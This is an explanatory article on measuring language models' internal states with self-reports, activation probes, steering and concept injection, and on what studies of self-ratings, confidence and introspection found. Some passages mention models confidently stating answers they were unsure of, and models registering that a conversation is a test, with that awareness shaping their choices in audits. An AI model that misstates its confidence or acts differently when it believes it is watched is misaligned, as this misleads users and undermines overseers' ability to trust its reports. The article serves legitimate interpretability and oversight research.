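# Measuring a language model's internal states without asking it to describe them

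## What is an internal state, and how can it be measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. Each run produces millions of intermediate numbers, and researchers want to know what they represent. For example, they want to know whether anything in the computation supports a confident answer, whether some part of it registers that a conversation is a test, and whether a bleak reply comes from something that works like sadness. The simplest way to investigate is to ask the model. Its answer, in words or as a number on a scale, is called a self-report. But the network processes the question before it answers, so the self-report comes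 from a computation that the question has already changed.

Developers still use self-reports. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a technical document called a system card with its new models, and recent cards include a welfare assessment, which examines states of the model that might matter morally. For the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic combined self-reports with observed behaviour and with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model's self-rated sentiment in automated interviews as in line with that of other recent models. Stated confidence matters to anyone who acts on an answer, but in July Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. For oversight, asking may not work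 at all, because a model can treat a situation as a test without any sign of this in the text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's report that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

### From a prompt to a reply

Suppose a user types "Will my tomatoes survive the frost?" A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network looks up a list of numbers for each token in a learned table. If the text becomes eight tokens, eight lists then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

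Each layer of this design, the decoder-only transformer, has an attention component and a component called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. At every position it computes a "query" vector q and compares it with a "key" vector k from that position and from each earlier one. The comparison is a dot product, scaled and passed through a function called softmax, softmax(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the vectors. The results are positive weights that sum to one. Attention then adds to the position a mixture of information from the others in proportion to those weights, so the list of numbers at "frost" can pick up something from "tomatoes". It cannot pick up anything from tokens further on. The MLP works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer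 as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer, and h″ for the vectors passed to the next layer. Both components add their output to the running vector at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original table entry plus everything the layers below have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and in which information persists unless a later component removes it.

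An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. In the residual stream, this list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A model with 96 layers computes 768 such activations for an eight-token prompt before it starts its reply.

The network converts the last layer's vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token, perhaps "Probably". The software adds that token to the text, the network computes a new column of activations for it, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the reply reads "Probably not. Very little does."

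To measure the internal state behind a gloomy reply, a researcher has to specify which layer's activations to read and at which token position or positions. The chosen position or positions are called the readout position. Averaging the activations over the whole reply can give a different result from reading them at its final full stop.

### What "a gloomy state" could mean

The weakest claim about the model is that its activations encode gloom, meaning that an observer with the right tool could predict from them that the text is gloomy. This is almost bound to be true, since the words "not" and "little" are part of the input by the end of the reply. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether emotion could be decoded from static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. The researchers averaged the vectors of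 all the words in a story and used the averages to distinguish stories about one emotion from stories about eleven others. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.88, although the instructions for writing the stories forbade naming the emotion. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Emotion can thus be decoded from an average of word vectors, which has no behaviour at all, so success at decoding it from a model's activations may reflect little more than the vocabulary of the text.

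A stronger claim is that the model is in a functional state, meaning that something in its activations affects what it does next. Showing this requires an intervention. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers steered the model by adding a vector for an emotion to its activations while it ran. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), this changed the model's preferences and its rate of misaligned behaviour. The word-vector result doesn't contradict that finding, because it concerns only what one can decode.

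Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions. Goldenberg (2026) objects to the name in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* because human emotions show variable neural signatures, whereas the representations in Claude are consistent and discrete. This difference is evidence against a likeness to human emotion, but not against the existence of functional states in the plainer sense of states that affect behaviour.

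Another question is whether the model has felt experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the model while it writes about tomatoes. Evidence for a functional state does not answer this. Anxiety-inducing prompts raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxation prompts partly reverse the rise, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does not treat the question of feeling as any less open because of these results. Researchers use probes, clustering and the study of geometric shape to examine encoded information, and combine these methods with steering to examine functional states. In this work, "internal state" refers to a property of a model's activations at a stated layer and position, without implying experience.

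### Asking, watching and reading

A researcher can ask a model about its internal state by adding a question to the conversation ("How sad are you, from 0 to 9?") and recording the number it gives. This requires only a chat window, but the number may not reflect the model's state. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) points out that training text is full of human statements about feelings, and that human raters may have rewarded or penalised particular answers about inner life. If a model outputs that it wants a glass of water, we have little reason to infer that it is thirsty. The same model can also play one character that claims to be conscious and another that denies it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) concludes that researchers cannot use conversation alone to distinguish real introspection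 from confabulation, a plausible account that is not based on the model's actual internal state.

Watching means giving the model more prompts and recording what it does, such as whether its next ten replies are also bleak or which tasks it picks when it has a choice. This method also works from outside the model. Barez and colleagues regard such testing as fast, cheap and indispensable, but a finite set of tests does not establish which mechanism produced the behaviour. The tomato reply might come from a lasting disposition towards gloom, or it might just be accurate gardening advice. Perez and Long add a difficulty peculiar to language models. Wincing is decent evidence of pain in an animal, but a system that developers have trained to imitate people can produce the human behaviour for different reasons.

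Reading activations requires much more access. The researcher needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the network, or must work with someone who has them. Anyone with suitable hardware can read the activations of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. In *Don't Ask*, a study of numeric self-reports, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used eight such models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. For Claude, the work depends on access that Anthropic controls, and Lindsey, who records activations from its production models, is an Anthropic researcher. Researchers must also work out which pattern in several thousand unlabeled numbers goes with gloom, often by using texts whose tone they already know. A pattern that predicts gloom may play no part in producing it, so Barez and colleagues want a targeted intervention before anyone makes a causal claim.

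### What a good measurement needs

A measure is valid if it tracks the thing it is named after. It must at least be consistent. Perez and Long describe a model that answers "No" to "Can you feel pain?" and "Yes" to "Are you able to feel pain?", so its answers do not measure pain. The measure must also change when the state changes, because a model that always rates its sadness at 2 is perfectly consistent whether or not its sadness changes.

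A measure of an internal state should move with that state in particular. Martorell and Bianchi call this property specificity and divide it in two. A measure of sadness should be specific to the state, following sadness more closely than it follows boredom or distraction. It should also be specific to the subject. In the tomato conversation, the user may well be sad, and the text is about dead plants. A measure that rises with any sad text would score this exchange high whatever the model's own state. Separating the subjects looks feasible in principle, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 has distinct representations for the emotion of the present speaker and that of the other speaker. But *Functional Emotion Without Character* also notes that the present-speaker directions (vectors in the space of activations) overlap with those from third-person stories. So a reading that looks like the model's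 own sadness may partly reflect a character's sadness.

A measurement should also not change the state it measures. Such a change is called reactivity, as when a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea. Martorell and Bianchi cite evidence that reporting an emotion can change a person's emotional response. The standard remedy is a comparison condition that differs only in the act of measuring.

Finally, a measurement needs an independent reference to check it against. A few states have one. If a model gives answers with a stated confidence of 90%, a researcher can collect a thousand of them and count how many are right. Perez and Long list other questions with checkable answers, such as whether the model takes images as input. But nobody has an independent record of how gloomy the network was at layer 40, and every candidate for one is another indicator with its own faults. The rating may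 echo training text, the bleak replies may simply be correct, and the probe may be detecting vocabulary. Lindsey creates a reference for a special case by planting a known concept in the activations and then asking the model about it, but this does not supply one for states that arise in ordinary use.

Perez and Long propose a way to test a model's self-reports without a direct reference to compare them with. They would train a model on many questions about itself that have known answers, hold back whole categories of question, and test whether accuracy carries over to them. To find out how much of an answer comes from outside knowledge, they would train a control model only on questions that need no introspection and compare how likely each model is to claim a given state. They would also check reports against the model's internals. If the model reports suffering, they would look for an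 internal feature that could plausibly be part of suffering, such as a drop in predicted reward. If it reports an experience of a dog, they would check whether its activations represent a dog. A match lends some support both to the report and to the choice of internal feature, though Perez and Long concede that both could be spurious. They expected the near-term results to be mostly negative, with internal evidence showing that reports come from shallow imitation or from science fiction in the training data.

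The proposal also has a reactivity problem, which the paper acknowledges, because training a model to introspect may create or alter the state being measured. The paper offers a partial solution for cases where training could only have added a state. If the trained model still reports that the state is absent, it was probably absent from the original model too. A report that the state is present doesn't show that the original model had it, since training may have added it. The larger difficulty is that the whole method depends on the internal measure, which therefore needs its own validation.

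### What copying does and what a question does

Reading activations has an advantage over asking the model, because it doesn't change what the model computes. Software copies h to another place in memory while the network runs, and neither of the two equations for a layer includes the copy. The next layer therefore receives the same h, and the logits and next-token probabilities are the same as they would be without the recording. (Steering, by contrast, adds a vector to h to change what follows.) A researcher can still misinterpret the copy by choosing a poor readout position or a bad probe, but that doesn't alter the state itself.

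A question adds tokens to the text. Because attention runs only backwards, these tokens cannot change the activations already computed for the reply "Probably not. Very little does." But the answer comes from the logits at the last position of the longer text rather than directly from those activations. That position did not exist before the question, and its residual stream starts from a different token and takes in material from both the question and the reply. A researcher can delete the question afterwards and continue the conversation as if nobody had asked, as Martorell and Bianchi did. This protects the rest of the conversation, but the network has already computed the answer from the altered state.

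Information about the earlier gloom could still reach the answer, because attention at the new position can draw on every token of the reply. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, however, and in the models Martorell and Bianchi tested, the ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it.

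## What does a question do to the state it asks about?

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask people about their own thinking. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the processes behind their choices and offer a plausible theory instead. Shoppers in one of their studies compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that some reports are still usable. People can say aloud what is on their mind during a task without much effect on how they do it, but asking them to explain themselves makes them infer an answer and can change how they do the task.

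Those arguments are mostly about accuracy. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) tested whether reporting an emotion changes it. They analysed data from 102 people who did hard mental arithmetic while an evaluator criticised two thirds of them. The evaluator sounded annoyed and incompetent with some participants, to provoke anger, and warm with others, to provoke shame. Half of the participants rated their feelings before and after the task, and the rest answered the same number of questions about technology. In the anger condition, cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute) rose only a fifth as much in people who had rated their feelings as in people who had not. In the shame condition, the ratings made no significant difference. The evidence that the two emotions respond differently is weaker than the evidence that asking has an effect, because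 the two anger groups had only 17 and 18 members and coders who watched silent videos could not tell the angry participants from the ashamed ones.

The comparison resembles a design that Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 for studies that test people before and after a treatment. Some groups take the first test and others skip it, which shows whether taking it changed the outcome.

Neuroscientists have tried to study perception without asking people to report it. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image and the person's perception switches between the two. Reflex eye movements can show which image is dominant, so nobody has to press a button. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues found that frontal brain activity around the switches weakened when people did not have to report them. The philosopher Ned Block objects that people who need not report what they see may still think about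 it, so the experiment does not separate perception from thoughts about perception. A similar worry applies to language models, since a network might compute an assessment of its own output even when nobody has asked for one.

### What a question can and cannot change

In the tomato conversation, suppose the user follows the bleak reply with "How sad are you, from 0 to 9?" and the model answers 6. The question doesn't change the activations behind the reply, and the model computes the 6 at a new position after the question. We can't tell from the number alone how the model arrived at it. Attention at the new position may have retrieved something the network computed while producing the reply, in which case the 6 carries information about the earlier state. The network may instead have inferred the mood from the words "Very little does", as any reader could, or produced a digit that tends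 to follow such questions in its training data.

A wording effect differs from reactivity, in which asking the question changes the state. If "How sad are you?" and "How unhappy are you?" get different numbers after the same reply, the phrasing has influenced the answer. Researchers can detect this by comparing two questions, but to measure reactivity they need a comparison case in which no question is asked. Carry-over happens later, when the question and answer stay in the conversation. The model can then attend to the word "sad" and to its earlier rating while writing the next reply, which may come out sadder. Deleting the exchange prevents carry-over but not reactivity.

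### The same conversation, asked and unasked

Researchers can't both ask a person a question and not ask it, so they compare groups of people and hope the groups are alike. With a language model, they can copy the conversation and ask the question in only one copy. Martorell and Bianchi did this with eight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, using 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After each reply, they added a rating question to one copy and recorded the number, while the other copy continued with the user's next ordinary message. The copies have identical activations up to the point where they split, so any later difference must come from the text that follows or from chance in the sampling of replies.

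Four probes scored the activations on scales from sad to happy (wellbeing), bored to interested, distracted to focused and planning to impulsive. Each probe is a direction, the difference between average activations in replies that the model wrote under opposite instructions. The main readout positions are Prior, the reply just before the question; Post, the start of the answer; and Next, the start of the following reply in the copy where the question was not asked. The Next position is an imperfect control because it comes after a different message, but no perfect control exists, since there is no new position to read without new text.

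The table gives the average association between the rating and the probe for the same state. A value of 0.33 means that when the probe score is one standard deviation (SD) higher, the rating is on average 0.33 SD higher. The last column uses the probe reading taken after a neutral question about length, at the same turn.

| State | Prior | Post | Post, after a question about length |
|---|---|---|---|
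| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Among the combinations of model and state with a positive and significant association, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings at Prior and 13.6% at Post. Selecting these combinations inflates both figures. Over all 32 combinations they are 1.0% and 8.4%, so even after the question, the probe leaves more than 90% of the variance unexplained. The change from Prior to Post also varies widely between combinations. For interest in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, the association rises from 0.11 to 0.88, but for wellbeing in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma it falls from 0.18 to −0.08.

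Timing could explain part of the gap, since the question asks how the model feels "right now" and Prior comes from earlier. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing its last response. This raised the association with Prior by at most 0.05, leaving it at or below 0.11 for all four states.

The question also moved the probe scores. At Post they were a median of 3.1 SD from their level at Next, and on average they moved towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive. The neutral questions, about length and formality, moved the scores by nearly the same amount and in the same average direction, so most of the displacement in the models seems to come from having to rate something, whatever it is. In humans, by contrast, Kassam and Mendes found their effect by comparing questions about feelings with questions about webcams.

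The question shifts the scores and also changes their ranking, which a uniform shift would preserve. Scores at the start of one reply predicted scores at the start of the next, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.77 and a median of about 0.5. Scores at Post came closer in the conversation to Next, but their correlations with scores at Next ran from −0.33 to 0.41, with a median of about 0.1. Some dependence on the past does survive. The link between rating and probe at Post grows stronger as the conversation gets longer, which would not happen if the question had erased the effect of everything before it.

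### Where steering works

The ratings have some connection to the probed directions, because steering along those directions changes the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi steered throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, and the rating moved significantly the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. In two it moved the wrong way. Switching from steering towards one end of the 0-to-9 scale to steering towards the other changed the rating by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about one point for each of the other states.

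Comparing these numbers with the effects of random directions of the same size gives mixed results. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, the probe moved the rating more than all 20 random directions did for every state except wellbeing. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, it did so only for wellbeing. For the other states, at least 11 of the 20 random directions had a larger effect than the probe, so small models' ratings are apparently easy to shift.

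A more telling experiment, run only in the 3-billion-parameter model, steered only certain positions. Steering the reply before the question shifted the probe score on that reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but moved the rating by 0.05 points or less. Steering from the question onward produced 68% to 104% of the effect of steering everything. Focus was a partial exception, because steering the whole conversation before the question moved that rating by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 for steering everything. Otherwise, the rating depends on the model's state along the probe's direction while it is answering, and hardly at all on that state during the reply the rating is supposed to describe.

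### Which state, and whose?

A rating of happiness should be more strongly associated with the wellbeing probe than with the boredom probe. In 9 of the 32 combinations, the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the state being rated. With four probes, chance alone would give 8. When the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA rated its focus, its rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

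The probes overlap somewhat, but the angles between their directions explain only 3% of the variation in these stray associations, and the correlations between their scores explain 11%. In most cases, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus also rise and fall together more than the corresponding probe scores do. A general tendency to give higher ratings when a conversation is going well would produce this pattern.

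Whose state the question asks about makes little difference either. Martorell and Bianchi had each model rate the user's state and also, in the third person, the assistant's. The model's self-ratings were associated almost as strongly with its ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with its ratings of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44), although they should match the assistant ratings much better. For focus, the association with the user ratings was the stronger one. The self-rating may be partly a rating of the conversation as a whole.

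Larger models do somewhat better on this last test. The displacement after a question also shrinks with size, by 0.28 SD per doubling in the LLaMA family and 0.11 SD in Gemma. But the association with the state before the question has no significant trend in either family, and the rating doesn't become more specific to its own state.

### The March version

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, had another title and a much more favourable conclusion. It centred on the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA and 40 conversations, with four other models in supporting tests. The most likely digit hardly varied. For focus it was the same in all 40 conversations at most turns. The rating was therefore an average over the ten digits, weighted by the probability p(k) that the model gave each digit k:

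rating = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

The model's numeric self-rating correlated with the probe score from before the question at 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the state. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the correlations reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest. Steering moved the ratings in the expected direction. The paper concluded that small models can introspect to a meaningful degree, that this ability improves with size for some states, and that numeric self-reports could complement probes.

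By October the design included more models and conversations, a reading after the question, neutral questions, questions about the user, and steering at chosen positions. Steering at chosen positions matters most for the causal claim because the March steering ran through the whole text, including the question, so it could not show whether the rating depended on the state before the question or the state during the answer.

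The drop in the correlations is harder to explain. The March figures pool all turns of all conversations. If both rating and probe stay low in a conversation about burnout and high in one about a birthday surprise, the pooled correlation is positive even if neither follows the other from turn to turn. The October associations adjust for the turn, and the variance figures concern changes within a conversation. These differences probably explain some of the drop, but they may not explain all of it, because when the October analysis compared different conversations at the same turn, the average correlation at Prior was still only about 0.1. Too many things changed at once to attribute the drop to any one of them. The later version withdrew the conclusion that the March numbers are evidence of introspection.

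### Doubts about the probes

At Post the network is about to output a digit, and by its last layers the activation has to determine which one. If preparing a high number for happiness pushes the activation towards "happy", the association at Post is partly a correlation of the rating with itself. The neutral questions do not rule this out. A network preparing a number for length has no happiness rating to encode, so we would expect the weak associations in the last column of the table whether or not this happens. The jump from Prior to Post is therefore poor evidence that models accurately report their state at the moment of answering. The weak association at Prior is safer to rely on.

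That weakness depends on what the probes detect. They come from replies that the model was told to write in a sad or happy manner, so they may respond to the mood the text expresses. The instructions in the March version told the sad assistant to use subdued wording and the bored one to keep its responses minimal. A rating question that permits only a number also calls for a minimal response, so the shift of roughly five SD towards boredom may have more to do with brevity than with interest. The researchers chose each probe's layer by testing it on first-person sentences from another source, which makes it less likely that the probes detect only style. But those sentences can express mood too, as one about trudging through the day expresses sadness. If the probes do detect expressed mood, the result at Prior means that ratings do not follow the tone of the last reply. A model could have a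 lasting state that showed up in neither its tone nor the probe score, and this experiment would miss it. Concept injection avoids that difficulty because the researcher knows which concept is present.

The models are also small by current standards, and Martorell and Bianchi ran them with weights compressed to four bits, which may distort both the activations and the ratings. Nothing in the results from 1 to 27 billion parameters suggests that increasing model size removes the problem at Prior. The strongest models of late 2026 are far larger, though, so the result doesn't show how they would behave.

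Even so, a shift of 9 SD or more in the previous reply had almost no effect on the rating, and a mislabelled probe does not fully explain that. Whatever the direction represents, steering along it strongly influences the rating only when the steering covers the answer.

### Confidence

Stated confidence behaves differently. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model computes its confidence on demand, at the last token before the rating, or around the end of the answer, storing the result for later use. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The text contained a question, the model's answer, a newline, instructions for rating confidence and a colon, after which the model gave its rating. Since the newline comes before the instructions, its activations can't depend on the request.

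They first steered one position at a time, using a direction that separates high from low confidence. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the newline had no effect. They then exchanged newline activations between questions. An activation from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the text of that question and answer was unchanged. Exchanges between two high-confidence cases had no comparable effect, which makes it unlikely that the newline merely stores the content of the answer.

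To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues switched to a short prompt that asked for a digit, then blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking the colon's attention to the question or the answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared six to eight layers earlier. So the information appears to go from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

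An effect of 21% against a background of 10% is not overwhelming, and Kumaran and colleagues call the stored route dominant without claiming that it is the only one. With a longer prompt that described each confidence class, blocking the colon's view of the newline had no effect beyond the background. They suggest that the information travels through the instructions, which take up more than a hundred tokens. But those tokens can also attend to the answer, so blocking the colon alone does not rule out that the model does some of the assessment after the request begins. The steering and exchange experiments are better evidence, because their results would be hard to explain unless something at the newline, which the request cannot affect, contributed to the rating. The pattern also appeared with mathematics questions, with Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in a model that reasons at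 length before it answers.

Block's worry is justified for confidence, because the network assesses its answer whether or not anyone asks for a rating. This helps the person who asks, since the report can draw on a state that existed before the question, but it doesn't make the report accurate. Gemma's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no question about confidence, reached 0.75. Six measures derived from the token probabilities explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while the newline activation at layer 40 explained 38.0%, so stated confidence isn't a copy of those probabilities.

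One possible reason a model would store its confidence and not its mood is that confidence is more useful. Whether an answer is right affects what should come next, such as a correction, and Kumaran and colleagues cite later work that links the position after the answer to error detection. In a conversation about tomatoes, a running record of the model's own happiness would have little use. The choice of readout position may also matter. Confidence had a causal effect at the newline but not one token later, even though a probe could decode it in both places. A probe score for a whole reply, such as Prior, could dilute a mood stored at a single token. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because both studies include a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The obvious test is to run both protocols on the same states, which nobody has done yet.

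### Self-ratings in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards compare the sentiment that Claude models report in interviews with the scores of emotion probes. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the correlations are moderate at best, and the probe readings come from after the question. As with the readings at Post, the activation may therefore already contain the rating that the model is about to give. A moderate correlation would be some evidence that the rating and the probe agree during the interview, but very little evidence about the model's state during the hours of coding or conversation that a welfare assessment is also meant to cover. To learn about that state, Anthropic would need to record the probe scores during the work and put the question to a copy.

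## Can a model report a state that is known to be there?

There is no independent reference for mood, so the weak results on self-ratings are ambiguous. If a rating doesn't vary with the probe score on the previous reply, the model may have no access to its earlier state, or the probe may be measuring something else. In concept injection, researchers create the state themselves, so they know which vector they added, at which layer, at which tokens and how strongly. If the model reports the concept when it has been injected, but not when nothing has, the report depends on the activations.

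This solves only part of the reference problem. The researcher knows which vector was added, but it is still a matter of interpretation whether a vector for "ocean" amounts to anything like a thought about the ocean.

### How concept injection works

To get a vector for a word such as "ocean", Lindsey gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activation at the token just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials but not on others, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the reply.

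A second model graded each reply. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, and it had to report an injection before naming the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written about the sea could infer from its own words that something was wrong. One unsuccessful reply read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, the production models never reported an injection. Weaker injections usually produced a denial, and much stronger ones produced garbled text or replies only about the concept.

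Lindsey also tested some mundane explanations. The same vectors did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". To check whether the model was claiming an injection only as an excuse to mention the concept, Lindsey used a prompt that let it name any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. However, the results depended heavily on the prompt's explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies showed any sign of the concept.

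### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first is accuracy, meaning the model's description of its state must be true. The second is grounding, meaning a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may be repeating its training data. The third is internality, meaning the state must affect the description from inside the network rather than through text the model has already written.

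The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires the model to register the state as its own before describing it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". This answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model could have produced it without first recognising the state.

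Successful injection trials meet the first three criteria fairly clearly. The evidence for the fourth is indirect, and Lindsey does not claim to have found the representation itself. A tendency to say "ocean" doesn't by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked whether there was an injection, so some further step must connect the two. Most of the later dispute is about that step.

Another of Lindsey's experiments looks more like ordinary self-knowledge. He placed an irrelevant word, such as "bread", in Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. But if he had added a bread vector to the activations before that word, the model described it as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the detection effect,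 which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

### From the injection to the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism for detecting injections in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They first tested whether a single "yes" direction could explain the model's reports. If it did, steering along a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and steered along the difference between them in both directions. For 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection.

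They then traced how the injection changes the model's answer. In the later layers, "gate" features promote the answer "No" by default. Soon after the injection layer, other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to additions along many different directions and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress the same set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

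The base model, which has had no training as an assistant, lacks this circuit. It reported an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about as often on trials that had an injection. In the OLMo 3.1 family, whose developer publishes checkpoints from each stage of training, training the model to imitate good answers did not produce the ability to tell these trials apart. The ability appeared with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it did not depend on any single subject in those pairs.

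Assistant training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar separation between detecting an injection and locating it. They added a concept vector at one of ten tokens, or at none, and read the answer from the logits at the first output position, so they didn't need a second model as a judge. Across three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, average accuracy on injected trials was 44% to 66%, against 10% for guessing among the positions. In each model, 32 attention heads (parallel units within the attention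 components) influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. Resetting the first group to its values from a run without an injection suppressed the reports, even when the second group still supplied the location. The accuracy figures are biased upward because Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that had worked best in calibration, but the evidence that detection relies on separate heads doesn't depend on that selection.

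### A hidden "yes"

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector is still present while the model answers, so a success doesn't show that the model can report an earlier state, which self-ratings failed to do. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated the injection from the answer. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during a first exchange whose text was fixed, and stored the keys and values that attention computed for its tokens. They then switched off the vector and added the question, so any trace of the injection could reach the answer only through those keys and values.

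When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues simply asked the model about an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. The sampled answers alone would suggest that the model could not detect injections. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the activation at an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. With an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% near layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the final two or three layers.

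More of this signal reached the model's output when the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document about how a transformer could carry such information forward. The probability of "yes" was then 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

Other results count against the conclusion that the model had learned to introspect. Its best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The Qwen model did about equally well when the prompt wrongly stated that researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so its answers do not seem to depend on the kind of intervention.

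General uncertainty may also explain some of the shift towards "yes". Injection hardly moved the answers to plain factual questions, but it moved the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, it moved those answers more than it moved the answer about injection. Uncertainty cannot explain why the intermediate layers also indicated which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the explanatory document, the scores in those layers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. But the researchers recovered this information with the logit lens, and the model did not report it unprompted.

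### Detecting a change without identifying it

The gap between detecting an injection and identifying the concept is even clearer in larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials. At its best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%.

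Of its 4,733 wrong identifications, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, an injection of "ocean" should sometimes lead them to guess "river" or "boat". Instead, they guessed common, concrete and pleasant words that had no apparent relation to what the researchers had added.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change detection and identification separately. In the standard prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." Replacing this with the injected concept, such as "Bread.", raised identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but at later injection layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones,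 after about 43 words compared with about 12 when the injection was at layer 35. It looks as though the model first detects that something is odd and produces a default word, unless continued steering pushes it towards the right one.

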